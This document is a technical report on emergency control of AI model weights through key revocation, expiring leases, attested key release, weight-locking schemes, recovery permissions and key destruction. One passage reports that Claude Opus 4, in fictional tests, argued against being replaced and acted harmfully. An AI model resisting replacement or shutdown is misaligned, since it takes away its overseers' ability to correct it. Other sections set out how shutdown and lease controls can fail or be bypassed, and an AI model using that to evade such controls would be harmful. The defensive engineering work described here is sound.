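Revoking the key prevents new copies of a model from loading from encrypted storage, as well as restarts that depend on the encrypted files. To stop a model that is already running, operators also have to shut down its machines. They should revoke the key first, because many clusters are built to restart automatically after a shutdown.

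Disabling the key before stopping the servers keeps automatically started replacements from reading the weights. On Lablup's cluster, software retried failed jobs automatically, typically after 11 minutes, and Meta keeps spare GPUs ready to replace broken ones. If a fleet's software replaces each stopped server after 11 minutes and staff need 20 minutes to stop them all, the first replacements will start loading the weights before the staff finish, unless the key is already disabled.

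Putting the lock first costs very little time, since sending the commands takes seconds. Staff shouldn't wait for the caches to expire before they turn to the machines, because a dangerous model could do more harm in the meantime. A sensible order would be:

1. Run the script that disables the root keys and removes permission to use them.
2. Cancel the model's jobs in the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, and turn off automatic retries and scaling.
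3. Block the model's network connections, which stops it from acting on other systems even before its machines are off.
4. Shut down the machines and detach their disks. On hosted services, delete the deployments.
5. Look for machines that loaded the weights while the revocation was spreading or with a cached data key, and stop those as well.
6. Check again after the longest cache lifetime has passed.

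If the model is attacking other systems at that moment, two people should start on the first and third steps together.

The fourth step means shutting down the whole machine, because ending only the serving program leaves the disk attached and may leave readable weights in the page cache. In-memory checkpoints can also survive in ordinary memory on a neighbouring machine. Investigators may want a copy of a machine's memory before it is shut down, but that copy would contain readable weights, so they should encrypt it under a new key and add it to the inventory.

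Cancelling the jobs also keeps them from restarting the model after the emergency. A job that kept retrying would fail while the key was disabled but succeed once someone re-enabled the key, possibly before anyone had decided that the model should run again.

Locking a training run first may also prevent it from saving its latest progress, so stopping it then loses everything since the last checkpoint. In 23 abnormal endings that Lablup examined, the average loss was about an hour of training. If the emergency is a suspected intrusion and nobody considers the model itself dangerous, the owner might save a final checkpoint before locking the key, but this gives the intruder more time.

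None of this helps with machines the developer can't reach. If an outside evaluator loaded the model before the lock, only the evaluator can switch it off. If the evaluator refuses, the model will keep running until the next restart. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a single server would run for 38 weeks on average before failing, unless the developer had made the model depend on a lease, a permission that lapses unless the developer renews it.

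## Making running models depend on a key they must keep renewing

Under a lease, a loaded model stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, whereas normally it would run until somebody stopped it. The owner can revoke that permission by not renewing it, which in principle could stop a copy on an outside evaluator's server without the evaluator's help. Whether this works depends on what the server does when a renewal doesn't arrive.

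### Imported keys that expire

The simplest lease needs only an ordinary cloud KMS. A developer that imports its own root key into AWS can set an expiry time, after which AWS deletes its copy. The developer renews the lease by importing the same key again with a new expiry time. AWS suggests "a very brief expiration interval" as an alternative to an external key store, because it might give similar control without the same risks to performance and availability.

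An expiring key carries less availability risk than an external key manager, which has to answer every request in a fraction of a second, because the developer only has to complete one import before each deadline. If the key lasts 12 hours and the developer imports it again every six, the developer's own systems can be down for almost six hours without stopping anyone from loading the model.

An expiring key also helps if an intruder takes over the AWS account and locks the developer's staff out. The staff can't disable the key then, but it still expires, and the intruder can't import it again without the original key material. Until it expires, the intruder can use it to unwrap data keys.

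AWS doesn't specify the shortest useful lease. According to its KMS FAQ, AWS sends customers a countdown to the key's expiry every few minutes, so a lease much shorter than ten minutes would give staff little warning that a renewal had failed. Frequent imports also mean keeping the original key on a machine that is nearly always online, where it is easier to steal than it would be in a safe.

This lease applies to the root key, so it prevents new loads but doesn't affect a model already in memory. For the key holder to control that model too, the machine running it has to request permission regularly, and the key holder needs some assurance that the machine will stop if permission is denied.

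### Attested key release

An ordinary KMS checks which account is requesting a key but not what software the requesting machine is running, so an intruder with a stolen account could request the data key from any computer. Attested key release also checks the machine's software.

This method relies on confidential computing, in which the processor sets aside a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this environment as an isolated part of the computer that protects data and code even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. The hardware also measures the software it loads by computing a short number from its contents, and changing even one byte of the software changes that number.

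NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure for its GPUs, which goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a key-release policy that lists the measurements of approved software.
2. The machine starts in confidential mode, and its hardware measures the software.
3. A verifier, which is a separate checking service, sends the machine a fresh random number, or nonce.
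4. The machine returns signed evidence about its CPU, its GPU and its software. The evidence includes the nonce, so the machine can't reuse an old answer.
5. The verifier checks the evidence against the approved measurements.
6. If everything matches, a key broker sends the key to the machine over a secure channel.
7. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

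The signatures in the fourth step come from keys built into the hardware, which the verifier can trace to the manufacturer. If one of those keys leaks, an attacker could forge the evidence and the arrangement would fail, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a set of design principles from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe several ways to bring the accelerator inside the protected boundary. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted weights that it can't read. In another, the CPU decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and encrypts them again for the accelerator. Accelerators without these features can be attached to the CPU's protected environment. The first arrangement looks best for a lease because only the accelerator holds readable weights that would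 later have to be erased.

### Erasing the weights when the lease lapses

NVIDIA's procedure releases the key when the machine starts. After that, the machine is like any other that holds a cached data key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design for running small private additions to a model. That design also makes a single decision at the start, and the paper suggests permission with an explicit validity period as future work.

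*ACLE-MCP* (2026) applies attested leases to a related problem, AI models that call tools on remote servers. The full system blocked all 190 attacks it was meant to block. When the check that evidence was recent was removed, attackers could again use out-of-date approvals. Reusing an approval for longer meant less checking but a longer period of exposure.

A developer could apply the same idea to weights by making each machine repeat steps three to five every few minutes, with the verifier issuing a new permission each time. No published system appears to do this for a large language model.

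The hard part is stopping the model after a key renewal is refused. A lapsed lease isn't enough, because the weights are already in the accelerator's memory. Trusted software or hardware must then erase the weights or halt the machine.

The simplest way to arrange this is for a small program in protected memory to erase the weights and any cached data key when the permission expires. The hardware measures this program along with everything else, so an evaluator who removed it before starting the machine would change the measurement and never receive the key. Once the machine is running, the protected memory should prevent the evaluator from altering the program. The program would also need a clock that the evaluator couldn't slow down or set back.

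But a measurement describes the software as it was when it loaded. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing doesn't protect against vulnerable code inside the boundary. An attacker who exploited a bug in the serving software might therefore switch off the timer while the machine still passed attestation. Putting the timer in a separate program, small enough to audit thoroughly, would reduce this risk.

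NVIDIA's driver offers a partial alternative. It keeps a setting that records whether the machine has passed attestation, and NVIDIA warns operators that if they set it to 0 afterwards, the driver won't load again until they reset the virtual machine. A lease program could deliberately set the value to 0, which would keep the driver from reloading but might not stop a model that is already running.

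Hardware could enforce a lease more directly by keeping the weights encrypted in main memory. *Tessera*, the design for small devices, does this with a circuit between the memory and the accelerator that decrypts the weights as they pass through. A secure part of the chip puts the key straight into that circuit's registers. Clearing those registers should stop the model almost at once, because the accelerator would receive only scrambled numbers. This is an inference from a design meant to prevent theft. Decrypting weights on every pass is too slow in software, but Tessera's circuit is meant to run at nearly the memory's full speed. Data-centre accelerators would need something similar built in.

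In the closest working example of revocable weights, only part of the model can be revoked. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models with TEE-GPU Execution* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts specialist knowledge into adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model's output. The main model runs on an ordinary GPU and calls on the adapters, which stay inside attested CPU environments. An adapter's owner can withdraw it by destroying its environment. In tests on GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, which have about a billion parameters each, the system matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. Requests ran 8 to 12 times faster than with the whole model in a protected CPU environment.

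Withdrawing an adapter removes its specialist knowledge but leaves the main model running. This could suit a developer that is worried about one dangerous skill and can confine it to an adapter, but it wouldn't stop a model that is dangerous as a whole.

Ganji (2025) notes in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* that physical attacks remain possible even on encrypted computation. An attestation therefore deserves less trust when the machine's owner might attack it.

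### Choosing the length of a lease

The longest that a model can run after revocation is roughly

*T* = *L* + *p* + *e*

where *L* is the length of the lease, *p* is the propagation delay and *e* is the time it takes to erase the weights or halt the machine. In the worst case, a machine renews its lease just before the last key server learns of the revocation, at time *p*. It then runs for the full length *L*, and enforcement takes a further *e*.

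A short lease makes revocation faster, but it also makes the fleet more dependent on the key service. A machine can't distinguish an outage from an attacker blocking its connection, so in either case it has to stop if its lease runs out before it can renew.

Servers should therefore renew their leases early. Suppose 1,000 servers have ten-minute leases and renew at times spread evenly across the fleet. If each server renews halfway through its lease, every server has between five and ten minutes left when an outage begins. If each waits until the last moment, a one-minute outage stops about 100 of them.

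The table compares ten-minute and 24-hour leases for this fleet. It assumes a one-minute propagation delay, which is Google's typical figure, and one minute to erase the weights.

| | Ten-minute lease | 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Each server renews every | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Renewals per day across the fleet | 288,000 | 2,000 |
| First servers stop after revocation | 7 minutes | 12 hours 2 minutes |
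| Half the fleet has stopped | 9.5 minutes | 18 hours 2 minutes |
| Last server stops | 12 minutes | 24 hours 2 minutes |
| Longest outage that stops no servers | 5 minutes | 12 hours |
| Outage that stops every server | 10 minutes | 24 hours |

The first three stopping times assume that every server can renew until the end of the propagation delay.

The number of renewals is manageable. Even ten-minute leases require only about three a second, though each renewal involves checking signatures and measurements as well as looking up a key. Outages are the bigger problem. An attacker who knocked out the key service for ten minutes would stop all 1,000 servers, and NVIDIA points out that confidential computing doesn't defend against denial of service.

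Restarting would lengthen the interruption because each server would have to pass attestation and load the weights again. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode slowed copying into a GPU from 51.6 gigabytes a second to between 3.5 and about 10, depending on the test. If eight GPUs shared the 500-gigabyte version of the invented model and loaded their parts at the same time, copying would take 6 to 18 seconds instead of about one. Fetching the file over a 10-gigabit connection would take almost seven minutes, and probably longer if 1,000 servers fetched it at once.

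One way to soften this is to stop the model before erasing it. When a lease lapsed, the serving software would immediately refuse requests but keep the weights in protected memory for another half hour. A server that regained its permission in that time could resume without reloading them. This would increase *e* for someone trying to steal the weights, but not for users of the model. The delay makes more sense if the main worry is what the model might do than if an intruder may be inside the machine.

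Staff also need to know which kind of failure has occurred. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* groups an unreachable key service with a refused request, but the expected error identifies the key, the policy version and who made the request. Staff can use that information to quickly find out whether somebody revoked the lease.

The propagation delay can cancel out the benefit of a short lease. If a revocation took three hours to reach every key server, as can happen on Google Cloud in exceptional cases, even a ten-minute lease would let some machines keep running for three hours and 11 minutes after the revocation. The service that issues renewals should therefore check one authoritative record each time. Spreading that record over many independent servers would make outages rarer but bring back the delay.

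A 24-hour lease is far too slow to be the main way of stopping a model on machines that the developer can reach, and staff would shut those down directly. It is more useful for an evaluator's server or a machine that the inventory missed, since either might otherwise run the model for months. A ten-minute lease might suit a model so dangerous that an accidental shutdown is clearly better than an extra hour of running.

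Leases also make it easier for an outsider to hold the key. With a 24-hour lease, a regulator or trustee could be offline overnight instead of having to answer every request within a fraction of a second.

### Confidential computing in practice, and its cost

The hardware for attested key release is already on sale. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of its data-centre GPUs. The company's *Release Notes* describe the first general release of a tested design for running AI software this way on Hopper H100 and H200 GPUs.

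AI developers have started to use confidential computing, mainly to protect their customers' data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs the company's models in protected virtual machines, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere's *Security Model* says the aim is to keep everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and responses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that also protects the weights. Its key management service allows decryption only for requests from inside the protected environment, so a developer could run its model on somebody else's computers without handing over the weights. The design covers only models that are answering requests, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup could defeat it.

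Sources disagree about whether the accelerator's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in GPU memory. *CloakLM* found that the hardware restricts access to that memory but does not encrypt it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe unencrypted data in the accelerator's private memory. It is safer to plan around these two accounts, because Asad and Grunseid assumed the security and measured only the overhead. If the two accounts are right, it is more important to erase the weights after a key lapses.

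Estimates of the performance overhead vary widely. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with and without protection, using up to eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a single older GPU in Google's cloud.

| Test | Fall in output | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
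| 229-billion-parameter model, four B200s, tuned | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same model, eight B200s, tuned | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 7-billion-parameter model, one H100 | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| 30-billion-parameter model, one H100 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

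The two H100 figures are recalculated from the measured speeds. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, protected speed.

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown to communication, since the GPU's own calculations hardly slowed down. Every command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, sending 181 commands separately made the step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Standard software normally reads out each token while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode made the GPU wait. A patch fixed this, and a 72-billion-parameter model then ran on one GPU with less than 1% overhead in most tests. Encryption between GPUs was harder to avoid, and it accounts for the slowdown in training.

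*EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an H200, where the penalty was high when the GPU handled few requests with short inputs and shrank as the workload grew. The H100 study didn't measure which steps caused its 15–17.5% penalty, so it is unclear how much of that better software would recover. The study recommends that operators with similar machines start with 15–25% spare capacity and then test their own workload.

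To match the output of 1,000 ordinary servers, a developer would need about 30 extra servers if each lost 3% of its output, or about 210 if each lost 17.5%. Neither study covers the overhead of renewing a lease, and Asad and Grunseid also excluded attestation, start-up and transfers between servers. The 2-terabyte version of the invented model needs at least two servers, so its overhead could be higher than any figure in the table.

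### Building the key into the model or the chip

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves useless without a key or a particular chip. Most of these methods are meant to make stolen copies unusable, and they work quite differently from a lease.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses some of the model's own weights as the key. Its method, AdaLoc, ranks the neurons in each layer by the size of their weights, removes the top 5% and stores them separately. Putting the removed weights back restores the model. The owner can also update the model by training only those weights, so the lock still works after updates.

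A small fraction can matter this much because the damage compounds from layer to layer. If the lock removes a fraction *α* of the weights in each of *d* layers, choosing the largest ones, the upper limit on how much the network's output can vary shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − *α*)^*d*. With *α* = 0.05 and 100 layers, less than 1% of it remains. The network then gives almost the same answer whatever the input. (The proof assumes a simple network with independent random weights, so it explains the effect without guaranteeing it for modern models.)

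In the main experiment, ResNet-152, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, scored 88.88% on a 100-category test with the key and 1.02% without it, about the same as guessing. Three earlier methods failed here because fine-tuning the locked model brought its accuracy back to between 76% and 87%. A simulated attacker with a fifth of the training data reached at most 28.3% on an easier test, where the unlocked model scored 92.6%.

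These results come from image classifiers and language models about the size of BERT, thousands of times smaller than the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. For that larger model, 5% of the 16-bit weights would be a 100-gigabyte key, which the owner would have to store and encrypt like any other large file. The other 95% would be readable, and nobody has shown how much it would cost an attacker to retrain a large language model from it. Encrypting the whole file is simpler and leaves the attacker no readable weights to start from. AdaLoc also doesn't stop a running copy, because a machine that has received the key holds the complete model.

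In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues at Cambridge, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind tested two kinds of lock that tie a model to a particular chip. One kind, a "hard" lock, encrypts the weights with a key derived from some property of the chip, such as how many clock cycles it takes to repeat an addition. Locked this way, ResNet18, an image classifier with more than 10 million parameters, was useless without the right key.

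The clock method gives a key of at most 20 bits, which has about a million possible values. In a 2025 poster, Clifford and colleagues estimated that each guess took 1.3 seconds with their most secure form of encryption, so one machine could try every value in about 16 days. Larger models would take longer per guess. But some GPUs built on the same chip share a fingerprint, so an attacker could rent a matching one instead of guessing. The starting state of a chip's memory could supply more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but using it would require firmware support that doesn't yet exist.

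A "soft" lock retrains the model so that it works well only in a form that the approved chip handles efficiently. With one such lock, ResNet18's accuracy on 100 image categories fell from 76% to about 1% in the wrong form. The researchers found similar effects with other image models and BERT. An attacker can restore the accuracy by imitating the approved chip in software, but this slows the model down. OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, ran at roughly half speed, which wouldn't deter many thieves. The researchers warn that none of their methods provides security on its own.

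Binding weights to a chip limits where a copy can run, and a lease adds a time limit. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) bind a model to a device without a time limit. They burn a key permanently into the device's fuses, and software in a protected part of the processor uses it to decrypt the model. In tests with small image models, this added about 6% to the time for each answer. The design is meant to work without a network connection, so the model's owner can't revoke it after delivery.

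## Restoring access after a lock

An owner can usually recover a locked model, because the encrypted files and wrapped data keys are still in storage. Staff have to undo each action that locked the model, then restart whatever stopped while it was locked. An intruder with the right permissions can do the same, which is the main argument against keeping the key.

### Undoing each action

Re-enabling a disabled key takes one command. The AWS command returns no output, so staff have to check the key's status to confirm that it worked. If a key has several versions, the emergency script should record which ones were enabled before the lock. Otherwise, staff might re-enable a version that the owner had already disabled because of a leak.

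Restoring permissions takes more care, because the owner has to know what they were. The script should save each key's policy and list of grants before changing either. On AWS, the owner has to enable the key before recreating its grants. Microsoft's *Azure SQL transparent data encryption with customer-managed key* warns that a permission change on a key vault may take around 10 minutes to take effect.

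An owner can also remove too many permissions. If an AWS key's policy gives access to only one user and someone deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the owner has to ask AWS to restore access. An emergency script should therefore leave at least one trusted account able to manage the key.

The owner can reconnect an external key store at any time, and typically does not need to reconfigure it unless the proxy's settings have changed. If the outside holder has replaced the proxy's login credential, as it probably will have after an intrusion, AWS requires the owner to enter the new one before reconnecting.

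An owner who deleted imported key material has to import their own copy of it into the original KMS key because, according to AWS, a new KMS key made from the same material can't unwrap the old data keys. On Google Cloud, a customer can restore even a destroyed key version if they originally imported it and still have the material, according to *Destroy and restore key versions*.

When an owner cancels a key's scheduled deletion, AWS returns the key in a disabled state (*Cancel key deletion*), and Google does the same. The owner can therefore stop the deletion immediately and decide later whether to let anyone load the model.

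### How long a deletion can be cancelled

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default waiting period | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Permitted range | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days, with no minimum for import-only keys | 7 to 90 days |
| When the customer chooses it | When scheduling the deletion | When creating the key | When creating the key vault |
| Can anyone use the key meanwhile? | No | No | No |
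| Can anyone end the wait early? | No, though the customer can delete imported material at once | No | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

AWS can wait up to 24 hours longer than the customer requested before it permanently deletes a key. Google Cloud and Microsoft don't let customers change the waiting period once they have chosen it, so a developer has to decide on it well before an emergency.

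The waiting period also gives the owner time to notice a malicious deletion. At AWS, an intruder would presumably choose the seven-day minimum. At Google, the owner sets the period when creating the key, and an intruder can't change it. If the period is 24 hours, a deletion scheduled on a Saturday morning could destroy the model before staff return on Monday. Google lets an organisation enforce a longer minimum, and can alert staff when someone schedules a key version for destruction. AWS customers can set an alarm for any attempt to use a key awaiting deletion.

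Deleting a key in Azure only hides it, and a second operation, called purging, destroys it. Anyone with permission to purge can do so immediately unless the owner has turned on purge protection, which is off by default. Most Azure services that use customers' keys, including Azure Storage, require purge protection, but a developer that encrypts its own files and uses a vault only to wrap the data keys would have to turn it on itself.

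### What doesn't return by itself

Re-enabling a key makes the weights readable again but doesn't restart the model. If Google Cloud shut down a machine because its disk's key was revoked, the machine stays off until someone starts it. Staff also have to resubmit any jobs they cancelled and recreate any hosted deployments they deleted. Each machine then has to load the weights again.

Recovering a deleted Azure key vault brings back the keys but not the role assignments that let people and services use them. Microsoft says customers must recreate those assignments. A developer that deleted a whole vault in a panic could recover it and find that none of its servers had permission to unwrap a data key.

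How an Azure SQL database recovers from a lock depends on how long its key was unavailable. If the key returns within 30 minutes, the database recovers automatically within the next hour. If the key is unavailable for longer, someone has to revalidate it in the Azure portal, and recovery can take a long time for a large database. Microsoft warns that settings such as the failover configuration, the restore history and the rules for keeping long-term backups will then be lost. A developer wouldn't store weights in such a database but might keep its inventory of copies there. If so, the database shouldn't depend on any of the model's keys.

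Staff can limit the damage from a premature unlock by restoring access on one isolated machine first. Before enabling the key, they would remove everyone else's permission to use it. They would then load the model on that machine and compare the file's checksum (a short number computed from its contents) with the one recorded before the lock. This comparison matters after an intrusion, because someone who could write to the storage might have replaced the weights. If the checksums match, staff can restore the other permissions in stages.

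### The Azure SQL deletions of January 2019

An automatic response to a missing key can do more harm than the interruption. On 29 January 2019, an outside company that supplied Microsoft with DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, released a faulty software update. Some Azure SQL databases lost contact with Key Vault, where their owners kept the root keys. According to Microsoft's statement, reproduced in *Azure Active Directory outage & RCA for Azure Cloud hicups* (2019), Azure treated the lost connection as a key revocation and deleted the databases.

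The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019) quotes a message in which Microsoft attributed the deletion of customers' databases to an automated process meant to act when customers removed their keys. Microsoft restored every affected database from a recovery point less than five minutes before the deletion. Customers lost anything they recorded in that gap, such as orders. The restored databases had different names, so customers had to rename them before resuming normal use. Microsoft called the number affected extremely limited and waived several months of charges.

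The same outage made the problem harder to see, because for a time Azure's monitoring alerts didn't fire and some customers couldn't sign in to the portal.

Deleting the databases was partly a design choice. The Register pointed out that Microsoft's guide warned at the time that a database would be dropped within 24 hours if a firewall kept it from its key vault. Azure SQL now makes the database inaccessible instead of deleting it. If Key Vault refuses a request, the database becomes inaccessible after 30 minutes. If the network has failed, Azure waits 24 hours before attempting to make the database inaccessible, and access returns automatically once the connection is restored.

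A developer should look for similar reactions in every service that holds its weights. Google warns that destroying a key can, in some cases, cause the encrypted resources themselves to be permanently deleted. If a storage service did that after a mere loss of contact, a network fault could erase the only copy of a model. (A lapsed lease is safer in this respect, because the encrypted file survives it.)

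People make similar mistakes without automation. Microsoft describes a customer that switched a database from a customer-managed key back to a Microsoft-managed one on 12 September. After seeing no problems, the customer revoked access to the old key on 28 September, and the database became unavailable within minutes. Microsoft now advises customers to keep every key they have used, because older backups still depend on them.

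### Who may unlock

An intruder with administrator rights can run the same recovery commands as the owner. Google's standard administrator role for keys, for example, includes permission to schedule and to cancel a key's destruction. The intruder may have the advantage, because on some clouds enabling a key takes effect faster than disabling it.

The remedy is to let many people lock a model but very few unlock it. AWS treats disabling and enabling a key as separate operations, and AWS's *cancel-key-deletion* lists a specific permission for stopping a deletion. A developer could divide the rights like this:

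| Right | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Disable a key | Several on-call staff |
| Cancel a deletion | One small recovery team |
| Enable a key | A second recovery team, with separate accounts |
| Edit key policies | Neither recovery team alone |
| Schedule a deletion or purge a key | A group with no part in daily operations |

If one team can cancel a key's deletion and a different team can enable keys, restoring a key that is awaiting deletion requires both teams, because cancelling the deletion leaves the key disabled. The second team could still act alone to enable a key that had only been disabled.

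Anyone who can edit a key's policy can give themselves the other rights, so policy editing is the weak point. But one way to lock a model is to remove permissions, which at AWS can mean editing the policy. One solution is a script that runs under its own account and makes a single fixed change. On-call staff could start the script but not alter it, and wouldn't need permission to edit policies.

The developer could also keep the keys in a separate cloud account. AWS doesn't let anyone cancel a key's deletion from another account, so an intruder who controlled the developer's main account would have to break into the second account too. This helps only if the main account's administrators can't sign in to that one.

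Microsoft similarly recommends reserving the final deletion of a key for a different, trusted role, so that one rogue employee can't both delete and purge it. A developer can go further by keeping the original of an imported key offline or dividing control among outside holders, so that cloud administrator rights alone wouldn't be enough to unlock the weights.

All these barriers can also keep out the rightful owner. If the lock were a scheduled key deletion and the recovery team were unreachable, the waiting period might run out before anyone could cancel the deletion, whereas there is no deadline for re-enabling a disabled key.

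### Reasons to lock before destroying

The most obvious reason to make a lock reversible is that the alarm may be false. A monitoring system can flag ordinary work as an intrusion, and an evaluation can overstate a model's abilities. A reversible lock limits the owner's loss to some downtime, whereas destroying the key could waste the whole training run.

Owners also don't always know what a key protects. AWS doesn't record how many files customers have encrypted under a key, so it can't warn them what they will lose by deleting it. Google recommends disabling a key version before destroying it and watching the logs to see what fails. If a process runs only once a quarter, the key should stay disabled until that process has run successfully. By the same logic, a developer with an archived checkpoint that somebody opens twice a year might wait six months, far longer than AWS's maximum deletion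 period.

Investigators may need the model too. Logs can show what a model did, but only someone who can run it can repeat the incident, vary the input and test explanations. Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to investigate after reporting a serious incident. The provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026.

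The rule requires providers to give notice, but not to get permission. Read literally, it restricts only investigations, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover destroying a key to contain an emergency. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is broader. Under it, any change that could harm the assessment would count as an alteration, and the test is whether the change affects the availability of data that investigators need or their ability to reconstruct events. Destroying the only key to the weights would very likely meet that test. A lock leaves the weights intact, but it could still hinder investigators if the incident logs were encrypted under the same key and the provider couldn't quickly restore access.

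The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The draft guidance excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category closest to a frontier model. The duty for high-risk systems isn't in force yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other rules may apply sooner. Google warns that destroying a key before a data-retention period ends could break record-keeping law.

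In November 2025, Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons for worrying about retiring models. One was safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and behaved in harmful ways when it had no other option. The others were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, that models might have interests of their own.

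Anthropic can retire or lock a model without breaking this pledge. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under the pledge, in January 2026. Destroying the key would break the pledge, even if the encrypted files survived, because Anthropic's stated aim is to be able to make past models available again. The pledge makes no exception for models that turn out to be too dangerous to keep. It doesn't cover unreleased models that never had significant internal use, so Anthropic could still destroy those.

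### The case for destroying sooner

A locked model is still worth stealing, because someone who has the encrypted file needs access to the key only once, at any later time. There may also be more copies of the key than the owner thinks. Microsoft warns that disabling or deleting a key in Azure doesn't invalidate copies that someone had backed up and restored to another vault. An intruder who had made such a copy could keep using it after the owner disabled or deleted the original.

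The risk that someone breaks the lock also grows over time. If it were 1% each year, it would be nearly 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. If a company promises to keep a model for as long as the company exists, the model is exposed for all that time, and a bankruptcy could pass the key to an owner with different priorities.

Even with good security, key holders could be coerced into unlocking a model. A government could order them to do it, criminals could threaten them, or a new chief executive could change the policy. Splitting the key among several holders makes this harder, but enough of them could still give in. Destroying every copy of the key prevents this, because the holders then have nothing to hand over.

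A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is false, *V* the value of the model, *r* the chance that someone defeats the lock if the alarm is real, and *H* the harm that would follow. Destroying the key immediately is the better choice when

(1 − *q*) × *r* × *H* > *q* × *V*

For a model worth $100 million, with an even chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance that the lock fails, destruction is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $10 billion. If the owner is 90% sure that the alarm is real, the threshold falls to about $1.1 billion. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the value of the evidence. Still, an owner facing an intrusion or an ordinary malfunction should probably lock the model first. Someone who believes a model could cause a catastrophe might reasonably destroy it even when the lock looks strong.

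Locking first is usually better because *q* changes with investigation. Within a few days, the owner may learn that the alarm was false or become nearly certain that it was real, and someone is unlikely to break a well-guarded lock in that time. The owner should therefore set a date for deciding what to do with the key, so that a temporary lock doesn't become permanent storage by default.

As an intermediate option, the developer could decrypt one copy of the model on an isolated machine, encrypt it again under a new data key, and wrap that key under a root key kept offline. It could then destroy all the old keys. Investigators would still have a model to study, and any encrypted copies stolen earlier would become useless unless the thief had also obtained their data keys. The offline copy would remain a target, but the developer would have only one root key to guard.

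## Destroying the key for good, and showing that it was done

To destroy a model by destroying its key, the owner has to find every copy of the key. That is far easier than finding every copy of the weights, but the owner can still miss one. Careful owners back up their keys so that they don't lose the data in an accident, and anyone with a remaining backup could use it to decrypt the model later.

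### Erasing tapes by forgetting keys

In the 1990s, deleting a file usually left copies on backup tapes, which many institutions kept forever. In *A Revocable Backup System*, Boneh and Lipton (1996) proposed encrypting each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. The system could then make the file unreadable on every tape by destroying the key, without anyone having to mount a tape. They pointed out that a court could order the owner of an ordinary encrypted file to reveal the key, whereas an owner using their system would no longer have it.

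The keys needed backing up too, because losing them in a disk crash would make every tape useless. But an old backup of the keys could make a forgotten file readable again. *Re: "Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers* (1996), a message on the cypherpunks mailing list, quotes Tim May's objection that keys are also data, so the scheme only moves the problem from one set of data to another. May offered to bet that many internet providers would keep backups of the disk with the keys.

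Boneh and Lipton had already published an answer:

1. The system keeps all the file keys together in one key file.
2. At every backup, it generates a new master key, encrypts the key file with it and writes the result to tape.
3. The master key never goes on the tape in readable form. An operator writes it on paper or a floppy disk and destroys the previous one.
4. When a user revokes a file, the system deletes that file's key from the key file. The last tape still has a copy of the key, which the current master key can decrypt.
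5. At the next backup the master key changes, and nobody can read the older copy any more.

With daily backups, a revoked file is gone for good within 24 hours. May's objection still applies to the master key, since an operator who kept the old slips of paper could read the old tapes. Boneh and Lipton therefore suggested a second method, in which an outside server creates a new key pair every day and erases all but the latest private key. Several servers could share this job using a threshold scheme, so that a few dishonest ones couldn't recover an old master key.

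Radia Perlman, in *File System Design with Assured Delete*, also gives the job to a minimally trusted third party, the "ephemerizer", because she considers it difficult to keep keys safe for a set time and then reliably destroy every copy. The design supports files with an expiry date fixed at creation, files deleted on demand, and classes of data that share a key. A root key for one AI model is much like the key for a class of data.

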